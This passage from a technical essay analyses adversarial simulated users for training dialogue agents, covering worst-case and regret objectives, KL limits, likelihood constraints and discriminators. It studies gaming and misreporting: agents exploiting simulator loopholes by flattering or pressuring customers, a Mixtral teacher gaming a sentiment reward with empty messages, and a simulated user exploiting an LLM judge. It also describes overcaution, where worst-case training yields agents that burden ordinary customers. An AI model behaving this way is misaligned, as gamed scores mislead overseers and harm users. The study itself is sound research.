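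A developer can make step 1 safer by enlarging U, but this may weaken the floor, because adding a user can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. U might be limited to users whose behavior is close to recorded conversations, who have a fixed goal, or who have reasons for resisting.

### An adversary that misses the minimum

The argument applies to the true minimum over U, but training only produces a particular adversary û. The agent's value with û and its value with real people are both at least that minimum, but either could be larger. The agent can therefore still get a high score against û by exploiting a loophole, which is now a flaw in the adversary.

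*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) provides evidence that a search can fall short of the worst case. Its system, StressSim, tests finished agents. For each task, an LLM repeatedly rewrites the simulated user's instructions, and the system keeps the versions that hurt the agent most, provided LLM judges still accept the user as valid. The search had a budget of 20 trial conversations per task. Raising the budget lowered the agents' success further, so 20 trials had not found the hardest user.

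On MultiWOZ, a test of multi-step bookings, the researchers measured the chance that an agent succeeds in four conversations out of four. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it was 0.92 with the standard simulated user, 0.62 with StressSim's, and 0.16 with a hand-written user built around requests for unavailable services. All three figures count only conversations that the judges accepted, so StressSim's search missed a far harder user that people had already thought of. On τ-bench's retail tasks, StressSim did find the hardest user, but by a small margin (0.10 against 0.14 for the hardest hand-written one).

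*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used MASP, the dialogue method that borrows RARL's alternating updates, to train an agent that persuades people to donate to charity. The agent succeeded in 85.9% of conversations with a user that imitated people, 78.8% with the trained adversary, and 73.7% with the least favourable of three simulators. The trained adversary was evidently not the hardest user in even a very small set, although the last two figures differ by only five conversations out of 99, which could be chance.

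The same experiments suggest that this adversary also had a loophole. When Liu and colleagues removed the part of the system that opens the conversation before the agent asks for money, the agent still succeeded in 72.7% of conversations with the adversary. But the share of conversations in which the agent succeeded and an LLM judge rated the user's behavior as rational fell from 56.6% to 28.3%. The agent was asking early, and the adversary often agreed without being given a reason.

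Further training should repair such a flaw, because the adversary loses reward whenever it gives in too easily. But the adversary learns only from replies it tries. If it gives in to some phrase 999 times out of 1,000, a batch of 64 conversations containing that phrase has about a 6% chance of including at least one refusal. Most batches therefore contain no refusal to reinforce, and the loophole may last a long time.

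Luck also complicates measuring the worst case. In *No Regrets*, a paper on robot navigation, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) sampled 10,000 random solvable mazes, ran each agent ten times on each maze, and selected the few percent where it did worst. They then ran the agent again on those mazes, because it had done badly on some of them only through bad luck. A dialogue developer could do the same with thousands of generated personas. The result is an average over bad cases rather than a true minimum, but it is much easier to trust than the lowest of several noisy scores.

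### Most customers are not the worst customer

Maximising the floor may be the wrong goal even when the floor is sound. If a fraction q of real customers are sceptical and the rest behave like the nominal user, F earns 0.9 − 0.6q on average and H earns 0.7 − 0.1q. F does better whenever q is below 40%. With 20% sceptics, F earns 0.78 and H earns 0.68.

Flattery is still a loophole here, since F earns 0.12 less with people than with the nominal user, but it is too small to change which agent is better. Worst-case training doesn't take q into account and selects H anyway. Ordinary customers then get an overcautious agent. For example, an agent trained against users who get their dates wrong may read every detail back to customers who had it right the first time.

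A developer can compromise by weighting the nominal user by λ and the worst case by 1 − λ in the training score. In the example, this selects H when λ is below 0.6, which is equivalent to assuming that more than 40% of customers are sceptics. Choosing λ well therefore requires some knowledge of the customers, which training against an adversary was supposed to make less necessary.

Adversarial training doesn't always make an agent over-cautious, though. MASP's agent also did better with the imitation user than agents trained without adversarial self-play (85.9% against 67.7% and 61.6%). Learning to handle resistance seems to have helped it with users in general, at least in simulation.

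The argument also assumes that the reward measures what we want. If the scoring program gives full marks to failed bookings, a high worst-case value guarantees high marks without guaranteeing that any booking succeeds. If the agent earns reward by selling people things they don't want, a high worst-case value means that it can sell them to even the most reluctant customers in U.

### The impossible user

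If U also includes a user who refuses everything, both agents have a worst-case value of 0, so the worst case no longer favours H. The agent learns nothing from such a user, just as it learns nothing from the overly strong adversary that Pinto and colleagues warned about. Liu and colleagues add that a user who always refuses is unrealistic, and that one who always agrees is no more informative.

When a customer can't be satisfied, a penalty for each turn makes the effect worse than a tie, because worst-case training then favours the agent that gives up. Under the restaurant agent's scoring (−1 for failure, −0.1 for each additional turn), an agent that tries for nine additional turns with such a customer scores −1.9, while one that gives up at once scores −1.

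*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with two policies in two environments. Policy A earns 0 in both, while policy B earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. Abraham Wald's rule of maximising the worst case selects A, giving up a possible 100 to avoid a loss of 1.

### Rewarding the adversary for regret

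Dennis and colleagues instead reward the adversary for the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best reward any agent could get. The economist and statistician Leonard Savage had proposed choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. Nobody can do well with a user who refuses everything, so regret with that user is zero and the adversary gains nothing by playing it. If F and H are the only possible agents, the example becomes:

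| | Nominal user | Sceptical user | User who refuses everything | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (flatters) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| H (helps) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

H has the lower maximum regret, so training selects H even though the impossible user is still in U.

PAIRED, the method Dennis and colleagues propose, uses a second learning agent to estimate the best possible reward, as Huang and colleagues' later method does. The adversary builds an environment, and both the main agent and this second agent, the antagonist, attempt it several times. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best result minus the main agent's average result. Training pushes the adversary and the antagonist to raise this estimate and the main agent to lower it. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the adversary gets the highest reward for the easiest task that the antagonist can solve and the main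 agent can't, so the tasks get harder gradually.

They also prove that, under two conditions, any policy with the smallest maximum regret succeeds wherever success is possible. The first is that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, meaning that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either group. The second is that some single policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, while failing a solvable task gives a regret of at least the gap, so a policy that fails one cannot have the smallest maximum regret. The second condition is demanding for dialogue, where what satisfies one customer may annoy another who has so far said exactly the same things.

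In the PAIRED experiments, an adversary placed the walls of the training mazes, and the researchers then tested the agents on mazes designed by people. PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials, while agents trained against a worst-case adversary solved it in 10% and agents trained with random walls never did. On the hardest maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, the researchers raised the adversary's strength over 300 rounds from a tenth of the robot's strength until the two were equal. At full strength, the worst-case adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

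### What regret gives up

The performance guarantee depends on the training objective. An agent with a maximum regret of 0.2 performs within 0.2 of the best that any agent could do with the real users, provided they are in U. It might still do badly in absolute terms if those users are hard to serve.

A more serious weakness is that the benchmark used to calculate regret can include scores earned through the loophole. H's regret of 0.2 with the nominal user is measured against F's score of 0.9, which F earned by flattery, so H is penalised for not exploiting the simulator's weakness. If H had scored 0.55 with the nominal user instead of 0.7, its maximum regret would be 0.35 and regret-based training would select F. Worst-case training over the nominal and sceptical users would still select H, because H's lowest score would be 0.55 and F's is 0.3.

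Even with the original numbers, an agent that may randomise still flatters some of the time. An agent that flatters in 40% of conversations has a regret of 0.12 with both the nominal and the sceptical user, which is lower than H's maximum regret. Using regret solves the problem of the impossible user, but it weakens the original argument for adversarial users.

Conversation might also let the adversary and the antagonist cooperate in a way that maze walls don't. An adversarial user could learn to give in only after some odd phrase that the antagonist has learned to say. The estimated regret would be high and the task would technically be solvable, but the main agent would be learning a password. Restricting the user to plausible behaviour might prevent this, if the limits are strict enough to rule out users who respond to passwords.

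### Why regret is hard to estimate

Many later methods drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the agent's own predictions of its reward. One estimate, positive value loss, averages how far results exceeded those predictions. Another compares the predictions with the highest reward the agent has obtained on the same task. Rutherford and colleagues tested both on 2,500 navigation tasks, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The estimate based on the highest reward correlated weakly with the success rate and not at all with how much the agent could still learn from a task. Positive value loss did a little better, but was so noisy that it often gave high scores to tasks the agent had already mastered.

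They suspect the cause is poor reward prediction when the agent can't see the whole situation. A customer's private wishes would probably make prediction harder still. Training on regret worked well where they could compute it exactly.

Their alternative scores each task by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of success. The score is highest at 50% and zero for tasks that the agent always or never solves. If we treat H's rewards as success rates, the sceptical user scores 0.24, the nominal user 0.21, and the user who refuses everything 0. This removes the impossible user without our having to know the best possible reward, and it outperformed the regret-based methods in all four of their test domains. It also fits group-based training like LOGIGEN's, where eight identical results produce no update. But it doesn't guarantee any minimum performance, and a customer who accepts or refuses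 at random gets the top score while teaching the agent nothing.

*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses positive value loss, one of the older estimates, to decide which tasks to repeat. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for errors in predicting what happens next, and proves that the right weight on this term gives a tighter bound on the estimation error. That weight depends on constants a developer would have to know or guess, and more than doubling it makes the bound looser than it would be without the term.

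### When maximum regret stops falling

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can stall even with perfect regret estimates. Some regret is irreducible because the agent can't tell two situations apart in time to treat them differently. The adversary keeps returning to those situations because regret is highest there, and the agent stops practising everything else.

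This happens in the example if F and H are the only options and the agent can't distinguish the nominal user from the sceptical one. The adversary settles on playing the nominal user 60% of the time and the sceptic 40%, and the agent's regret stays at 0.12. Suppose there are also customers who write in Spanish, with whom the agent could easily improve by 0.1. The agent's regret with them is below 0.12, so the adversary never plays them and the agent never makes that improvement.

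Beukman and colleagues propose solving the game in rounds. After the first round, the agent keeps its behaviour in every situation that could arise with the users already played, and a new adversary searches for the highest regret among the remaining users. Each round preserves the earlier guarantee and can only improve the worst case among the remaining users. In a maze, a developer can check whether an earlier maze could have produced a given sequence of observations. But a language model gives almost every sentence some small probability, so almost any conversation could have come from an earlier user, and a developer would need to set a probability cut-off to apply the method.

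### Paying the adversary to hold back

A simpler approach leaves out the best possible agent and gives the adversary a reward it can lose. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to change lanes while an adversary disturbed its steering and acceleration. When the rewards were directly opposed, the car became too cautious, never recovered from early defeats, or overfitted to an adversary that always applied the maximum disturbance. The researchers then gave the adversary a fixed bonus whenever its disturbance stayed below the maximum.

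The bonus helped only when combined with a training method in which each player practises against the other's average past behaviour. When the researchers changed the car's steering response or the distance between its axles, the policy trained with both was safer than a policy trained without an adversary and gave up only a little reward. The other adversarially trained policies had lower rewards and more collisions than that baseline.

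The flattery example shows why the size of the bonus matters. Suppose the adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward, plus 0.5 for playing a customer who can be satisfied. Against F, playing the sceptic gives the adversary 0.2 and refusing everything gives it 0, so it plays the sceptic and the agent learns to help. Against H, playing the sceptic gives it −0.1, so it goes back to refusing everything. The bonus has to exceed the agent's reward with the sceptic, which rises as the agent improves. But if the developer gives the bonus for mildness, as Ma and colleagues did, a very large bonus leaves the adversary little incentive to be difficult.

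Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, avoid choosing a bonus by having the adversary maximise a ratio, the agent's total cost divided by the total squared size of the disturbance. Doubling a force quadruples its squared size, so it raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. They state that the method has no formal worst-case guarantee, because it measures the ratio for one trained adversary, not the highest ratio that any adversary could reach.

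The results depend heavily on the task. Their controller let a double pendulum fall in 8% of trials under a steady push, at a force where the main alternatives let it fall in 54% to 100%. On an easier single pendulum with no push, it had an average cost of 1.91, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training and 0.59 for RARL. The difference from RARL was not statistically significant over 20 runs, but it is consistent with the controller having become over-cautious.

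For a conversation, the denominator would be the user's departure from the nominal user. Agents fail with the nominal user too, and dividing that fixed harm by a tiny departure gives an enormous ratio, so one could count only the additional harm. Against H, the sceptic lowers the reward by 0.1 and refusing everything lowers it by 0.7, so the adversary prefers the sceptic only if refusal counts as more than seven times as large a departure. That depends on how one measures the distance between two ways of talking. Real customers say no fairly often, so a measure based on how common each reply is might not put refusal that far away.

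## Plausibility as closeness to recorded behaviour

The most direct way to limit an adversarial user is to collect conversations between people and agents and keep the adversary's behaviour statistically close to that of the people in them. If people often refuse an offer in these conversations, a plausible set built from them will include refusal. It will leave out a customer who replies to every question with random digits.

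There are several ways to measure closeness. A KL penalty compares each of the adversary's messages with what a model of the recorded users would have written. A likelihood constraint requires the adversary to keep predicting the recorded messages well. A discriminator is trained to distinguish the adversary's conversations from real ones. These measures give similar results in familiar situations but very different ones when the agent does something new.

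### A penalty for departing from an imitation model

The nominal user here is an imitation model, a language model trained to give high probability to what the recorded person said next. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026) describes this as maximising the log-likelihood of real user actions, given what the user has seen and done so far. Write u₀ for the imitation model and u for the adversary. At one turn, after conversation h, the KL divergence of the adversary from the imitation model is

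KL(u ‖ u₀) = Σ_x u(x | h) · ln [ u(x | h) / u₀(x | h) ]

where the sum runs over all possible replies x. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and infinite if the adversary ever gives a reply that the imitation model considers impossible. If the imitation model gives a reply 5% of the time and the adversary always gives it, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3 nats.

The adversary then minimises V(π, u) + β · KL(u ‖ u₀), where β sets how strongly departures from the imitation model are penalised. At a single turn, the best adversary follows the rule suggested earlier for adapting QARL's curriculum to conversation, with β in place of the temperature α. A lower β therefore makes damaging replies more likely.

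*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) uses this kind of penalty to keep a strong board-game player close to a model of human play. In dialogue, MASP also has a KL term, while *MIMESIS* trains its simulated users without one.

The choice of KL divergence over total variation distance matters. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, so a limit of 0.05 would let the adversary do something no person has ever done in 5% of conversations. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the learner's reward, which for an adversarial user are the most damaging replies.

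### Small departures add up

The divergence of a whole conversation is the sum of the divergences at its turns, averaged over the conversations that the adversary produces. A limit of 0.1 nats per turn lets the adversary raise a reply's probability from 1% to only about 8% at a single turn, but it allows a total divergence of 2 nats over 20 turns.

Suppose that customers ask for a supervisor in 1% of recorded conversations. If the adversary raises that share to q, the divergence is at least

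q · ln(q / 0.01) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q) / 0.99)

At q = 0.58, the two terms are 2.355 and −0.360, which sum to 1.995. With a limit of 2 nats, the adversary can therefore ask for a supervisor in up to 58% of conversations.

The adversary can reach 58% only if it can use the 2 nats on whichever turns help most. A separate cap of 0.1 nats on every turn is stricter, but often not by much. If the request is equally likely at each of the 20 turns, its probability per turn is about 0.05%. The cap lets the adversary raise this to 3.2%, so the request appears in 47% of conversations. The cap works well only for behaviour tied to one particular turn, such as the reply to a final confirmation, where it keeps a behaviour with a 1% probability from rising above 8%.

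This isn't necessarily bad, because some customers do ask for a supervisor and an agent should practise with them. But a developer who expects 0.1 nats per turn to produce typical customers will be surprised. The figure looks even smaller when training code reports it per token (a word or part of a word). At 25 tokens per message, 2 nats over 20 turns is 0.004 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about the total.

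### An inhuman habit can be cheap

Cohen and colleagues studied agents held close to a model of human behaviour, but their argument applies to any learner under a KL limit, including an adversarial user. In their experiment, the language model Mixtral wrote both sides of a chat between a teacher and a student. The researchers trained the teacher to get replies with positive sentiment from the student, and limited its total KL divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

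With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. This led the student to reply with empty messages too, each of which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, the original model also predicted empty messages, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly its whole budget on the same change, with moderate success.

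A budget of 10 nats lets the trained teacher always do something that the original model does in only one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. The trained teacher was therefore probably further from real people than from the original model of them. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the chat without raising the budget, silence stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20.

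An adversarial user could probably do the same by repeating "no". After four refusals in a row, a language model tends to assign a high probability to a fifth, so the KL penalty for refusing falls as the refusals continue.

More data may not solve this. An imitation model in effect weighs many hypotheses about how people behave. For every hypothesis that fits the records, another makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts whatever behaviour serves the learner's objective. Both fit the records equally well, so a careful imitator has to give the second some weight. If that weight is one in 1,000, the learner's penalty for following the second hypothesis is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the conversation continues. Cohen and colleagues prove a bound of this kind that doesn't tighten directly as the data grow. More data only make simple new events rarer,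 and do so very slowly. The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis. The Mixtral experiment supports parts of the argument but, as they acknowledge, doesn't verify all of it.

They also report that a fixed penalty per token was too small to matter once the teacher found a rewarding strategy, and that a penalty large enough to stop the strategy prevented the teacher from learning anything. They solved this by building the total budget into the network. Someone training an adversarial user with a fixed β could well have the same problem.

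Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each reply the lowest probability that any well-supported hypothesis assigns to it. Where the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. For a simulated user, asking for help would mean finding out what a real customer says at that point. No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator at scale, though Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of models may be a step towards it.

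### An adversary that must still fit the data

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses the likelihood constraint in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from logs without acting in the real environment. A common approach is to fit a model of the environment to the logs and train the agent inside that model. The agent then learns to exploit the model's errors, which is the simulator loophole in another setting.

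The logs D contain situations s, actions a and what happened next. Let T̂_MLE be the model that fits them best and TV the total variation distance. The plausible set contains every model T̂ that satisfies

E_D [ TV( T̂_MLE(· | s, a), T̂(· | s, a) )² ] ≤ ξ

and the agent maximises its value under the worst model in the set. Because the limit applies to an average, ξ = 0.01 allows a distance of 0.1 in every recorded situation, or a completely different model in 1% of situations and a perfect match in the rest. For 20-turn conversations, that 1% is one arbitrary reply in every five conversations.

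Uehara and Sun proposed this formulation in 2021 and proved that the set contains the true environment with high probability. If the family of models under consideration includes the true one, the first premise of the argument for worst-case training can therefore be established from data. They also proved that the resulting agent does nearly as well as any policy whose behaviour the logs cover.

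RAMBO turns this into an algorithm by making the environment model itself the adversary. It first fits the model to the logs. It then alternates between improving the agent on short simulated runs that start from recorded situations, and updating the model to reduce the loss

λ · V(π, T̂) − E_D [ log T̂(s′, r | s, a) ]

The second term rewards the model for predicting the recorded outcomes. Rigter and colleagues use it in place of the distance limit because it is easier to compute. The first term rewards the model for harming the agent. To reduce it, training compares each simulated outcome with what the agent could expect,

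A = r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward after action a. When A is positive, the outcome was better for the agent than expected, and the update makes it less likely. When A is negative, the update makes it more likely.

In a conversation, the outcome of the agent's message is the user's reply, so RAMBO's update would apply to the simulated user. The policy-gradient update described earlier scores every message in a conversation by the final result. RAMBO's update scores each reply separately, but it needs a critic that can estimate the value of an unfinished conversation.

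On 12 sets of logs from simulated robots, RAMBO's normalised scores totalled 826.2, compared with 694.4 without the adversarial updates. Part of that gap comes from choosing the best of three settings for each dataset after seeing the results. When Rigter and colleagues chose the settings from the training logs alone, the total was 785.5, so the adversary still seems to have helped. RAMBO did badly on a set of maze tasks, scoring 67.0 against 378.0 for the best competitor. On some datasets, it did best with λ set to zero.

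### What happens when the adversary gets stronger

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (*Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, 2026) noticed that RAMBO's λ was only 0.0003 and tried other values. On the dataset they show in detail, the agent's estimates of its own future reward were about the same at 0, 0.0003 and 0.005, so the adversary had little effect on them. At 0.05, the estimates diverged to large negative values. At 0.1, the adversary's gradients exploded as well and training collapsed.

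They give two causes. The first is that RAMBO fixes λ by hand, whereas in the original problem λ comes from a multiplier that should adjust until the constraint just holds. The second is that the adversarial update pushes the model towards outcomes where the agent's value drops sharply, and nothing limits how far that value can fall outside the logs.

For each outcome in the logs, the ROMI method finds the outcome within a distance ξ that has the lowest value for the agent, and trains the model to predict outcomes about that bad. A second component reweights the logged examples to keep the model's predictions of real outcomes accurate. Each increase in ξ, from 0.01 to 10, lowered the value estimates without making them collapse. On the 12 robot datasets, ROMI scored 953.5 in total, against 804.1 for RAMBO in the same comparison.

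These results don't quite settle how much RAMBO's adversary contributed. Rigter and colleagues found that removing it lowered the scores, while Qiao and colleagues found that a λ of 0.0003 barely changed the value estimates. Both can be true, since an adversary could improve the agent's choices without changing its average estimate by much. Count-MORL, which has no adversary, scored 927.5. It counts how often each situation and action appear in the logs to judge where the model is unreliable. The equivalent in dialogue would be to lower the agent's reward for steering a conversation into situations that are rare in the logs, which is much simpler than working out what the worst customer would say in them.

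ROMI would be hard to adapt to conversation. A small change in a robot's joint angles leaves it in a similar situation, but "Yes, book it" and "No, don't book it" have opposite effects on the agent's reward even though they are close by most measures of wording.

### When the agent says something new

The agent in the first example of a loophole opens by asking what the customer would settle for if the original request fails. If the logs come from an older agent that never asked this, the likelihood constraint has no recorded replies to compare with the adversary's. In theory, the adversary can then respond to the question by hanging up every time.

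That closes the loophole. But if the agent discovers a question that would really help customers, the adversary can hang up on that too. Training will therefore favour agents that stay close to what the older agent said. This fits Uehara and Sun's guarantee, which compares the agent only with policies that the logs cover. For a robot that can't safely experiment, this may be a fair price. A company that trains a new agent because the old one was poor has more to lose. (In practice, a neural network's replies to familiar questions will influence its replies to new ones, so the adversary won't be completely free.)

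A KL penalty has the opposite effect. The imitation model has to predict how people would answer the new question, and a model built on a helpful LLM may predict that they comply. Suppose it answers 95% of the time and refuses 5%, while 60% of real people would refuse. If the KL divergence at that turn is limited to 0.1 nats, the adversary can refuse at most 17% of the time. Matching the real rate would require about 1.1 nats. The constraint keeps the adversary close to the imitation model's error, so the agent can keep exploiting it.

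The records don't show how people respond to the new question, and neither constraint can provide that information. A developer can get it only by letting some people talk to the partly trained agent and adding those conversations to the records.

### Training a simulated user to pass as a person

A discriminator can, in principle, measure how far a simulated user is from real users without an imitation model. Suppose the discriminator is given equal numbers of real and simulated conversations and estimates the probability p that each one is real. If the discriminator is ideal, ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log of the ratio of the conversation's probability with a real user to its probability with the simulated user. The average of this log ratio over simulated conversations is minus the KL divergence of the simulated user from real users.

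Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, train a simulated user with this quantity. Most of the team work for Slingshot AI, the company behind the mental health chatbot Ash, and their data are conversations that Ash's users agreed to share. They first fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 160,000 of these sessions. They then repeated the following steps for three rounds:

1. Generate simulated sessions and train a new discriminator to tell them from real ones. It makes a prediction after every user message.
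2. Score each simulated message by how much it changed ln(p / (1 − p)). The scores add up to the discriminator's verdict on the whole session.
3. Take the two worst messages and sample eight alternatives for each.
4. Train the simulated user to prefer the best alternative over the worst, keeping only pairs where the better message made the session look more real and the other made it look less real.

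The discriminator columns below give the correlation between the discriminator's verdicts and the truth, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human column gives the share of pairs in which annotators correctly picked the real session. For the last column, Zhu and colleagues had an LLM count problems such as unempathetic replies in each chatbot's conversations, then compared the problem rates for simulated users with those for real users across 14 chatbots.

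| Simulated user | Discriminator, turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Human accuracy | Correlation with real problem rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 67% | 0.53 |
| After round 1 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 64% | 0.69 |
| After round 2 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 56% | 0.82 |
| After round 3 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 55% | 0.78 |

The simulated user clearly became harder to detect. Each row also shows that small departures from real behaviour add up over a conversation. After one message, the discriminator could barely do better than chance against the trained versions, but after ten it had a fair amount of evidence to use. The mix of problem types also moved closer to the real one, as the KL divergence between them fell from 0.67 to 0.15.

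In the human evaluation, four members of the team judged 25 pairs each for every simulated user. With only 100 judgments per row, the fall from 67% to 55% could be chance. Fourteen chatbots are also too few to estimate the correlations in the last column precisely.

DIAL trains the simulated user to be realistic but not to be difficult. To build an adversarial user, a developer could add the discriminator's score to the adversary's reward. However, the real sessions come from older agents, so if the new agent behaves unusually, the discriminator can identify the simulated sessions from the agent's messages and may mark them as fake whatever the user does.

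### A Turing test for single replies

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use an LLM as the discriminator. Their method, Turing-RL, trains an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write as a particular person, given samples of that person's earlier messages. A much larger model sees the person's history and two replies to the same conversation, one real and one generated, and rates from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be real. A 7 means it is most confident in the generated reply. For a rating s, the reward is

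(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The formula treats every rating above 5 as a 5. Wang and colleagues added this cap because in early runs the simulated user learned to seem more human to the judge than real people did. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the simulated user was exploiting the judge.

They then showed 360 participants a person's history and two replies, and asked them to choose the reply they thought was real. They collected 600 judgments for each model on each of two datasets. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time.

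| Training | Chats with AI assistants | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, Turing-RL clearly improved on fine-tuning but did no better than the similarity reward. On the chats, its win rate of 57% was significantly higher than those of the other two methods. But fine-tuning alone had already reached 49%, which left hardly any room to become more realistic by this measure. Participants chose Turing-RL's replies more often than the real ones, which the cap was supposed to prevent. The simulated user may have learned what people expect a human reply to look like.

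Turing-RL also writes only one reply to an existing conversation between other people. Neither the training nor the test shows what it would do over several turns, such as whether it would show impatience with an agent that keeps misunderstanding it.

### Does sounding human mean reacting as a human would?

If nobody could distinguish a simulated user's whole conversations with agent A from real people's, the simulated user would have to respond to A's messages as people do, including by getting annoyed when a person would. But this inference holds only for the conversations that A produces. The agent keeps changing during training, so the simulated user needs to react realistically to an agent that was not in its data.

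Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *ConvApparel*. In it, 897 paid participants had 4,146 conversations with a clothes-shopping assistant. Participants were not told that about a fifth of the conversations went to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords, wandered off topic and used a degraded search. After each conversation, participants rated how they had felt at every turn. Average frustration was 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one. Average satisfaction was 0.23 with the bad assistant and 0.38 with the good one.

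The researchers compared three simulated users, all built on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, the second also received three similar human conversations at every turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the data. For the main test, which they call counterfactual validation, the researchers gave the second and third only conversations with the good assistant. They then had these simulated users talk to the bad assistant and checked whether their behaviour shifted as people's had.

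Both shifted in the right direction, becoming more frustrated, asking more clarifying questions and accepting fewer recommendations. The prompted user largely failed to adapt. In a Google blog post about the work, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe it as "unnaturally polite and patient". The reverse test, from the bad assistant to the good one, gave similar results for the user given example conversations.

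However, none of the three sounded human. A trained discriminator told real conversations from simulated ones with 99% accuracy, and gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.004 of being real. A simple classifier based on single words and word pairs reached 92% accuracy. A simulated user can therefore react roughly as people do and still be easy to identify from its wording.

That is a problem for using a discriminator to limit an adversary. If the discriminator can tell real conversations from fakes by counting words, it rewards the adversary mostly for matching people's vocabulary and very little for matching their reactions. It also detects only the kinds of fakes it was trained on. When Meshi and colleagues trained one with fakes from the prompted user alone, it classified almost all of the fine-tuned user's conversations as real. An adversary that changes during training could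 go undetected in the same way unless the developer keeps retraining the discriminator, as DIAL does.

Counterfactual validation comes closest to testing what an adversarial user needs, but the evidence so far is limited. An LLM estimated the simulated users' frustration from the transcripts, and its estimates correlated only weakly with the frustration participants reported (about 0.17, and human observers did no better). The study also tested only one kind of change, from a good assistant to a bad one. An agent that exploits a loophole may flatter or pressure the customer without seeming bad, and a simulated user that gets realistically annoyed at poor search results could still be swayed by either tactic. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) has since added a second dataset, collected with the same protocol. Testing for loopholes would require another assistant that uses the suspect tactic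 on real people.

### Customers who are real but rare

Limits based on frequency also restrict how often an adversary can simulate unusual people. If a type of customer makes up a fraction p of the records, an adversary that always plays that type has a divergence of ln(1/p) nats. A limit of 2 nats allows this only for types that make up at least 13.5% of customers. Always playing a type that makes up 1% would require a limit of 4.6 nats, and one that makes up 0.1% would require 6.9.

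The divergence may be larger in practice, because imitation models tend to lose rare behaviour. Zhu and colleagues found that the variety of their simulated user's phrases rose when they increased the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 40,000 sessions, but fell below its starting level at 160,000, as the model learned common patterns and lost rare ones. If the model gives a type that makes up 1% of customers a probability of only 0.1%, the divergence of a simulated user that always plays that type rises from 4.6 to 6.9 nats. The increase could be largest for groups that simulated users already imitate badly, such as the speakers of Indian English in Seshadri and colleagues' study. An agent trained under a tight limit on divergence might never practise with a difficult customer from such a group.

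Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem, because it also admits behaviour that no person shows. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher appeared part of the time under a limit of 10 nats, which is about the limit needed to always play one customer in 22,000.

A better approach may be to let the adversary choose any type of customer and penalise it only for departing from how that type behaves. It could then play a rare customer in every conversation without penalty, as long as it behaved like one. This requires enough recorded conversations of each type to train on, and there may be only a handful for the rarest types.

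When the records contain neither a rare customer nor a malfunctioning simulated one, the two can't be told apart by frequency. A person reading both transcripts can often tell which is which by asking what the customer is trying to get and whether the messages serve that purpose. StressSim uses LLM judges for this kind of check.

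## Plausibility as pursuing a fixed goal

Goal preservation treats a simulated user as plausible if they are trying to get something done, even if they resemble no customer in the records. The user may be rude, vague or slow, but must still want the outcome the task assigns and supply the information the agent needs to reach it. Because this limit on the adversary doesn't depend on how common a behaviour is, it allows rare customers whom a KL penalty would suppress. In a booking task, it excludes a user who refuses everything, because that user no longer wants the booking.

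Unless the simulated user's goal is fixed, changing it may be the adversary's easiest attack. τ-bench counts a task as a success only if the database ends in the state that the original instructions call for. If those instructions rule out store credit but the simulated user accepts it anyway, an agent that issues the credit as agreed will fail the task.

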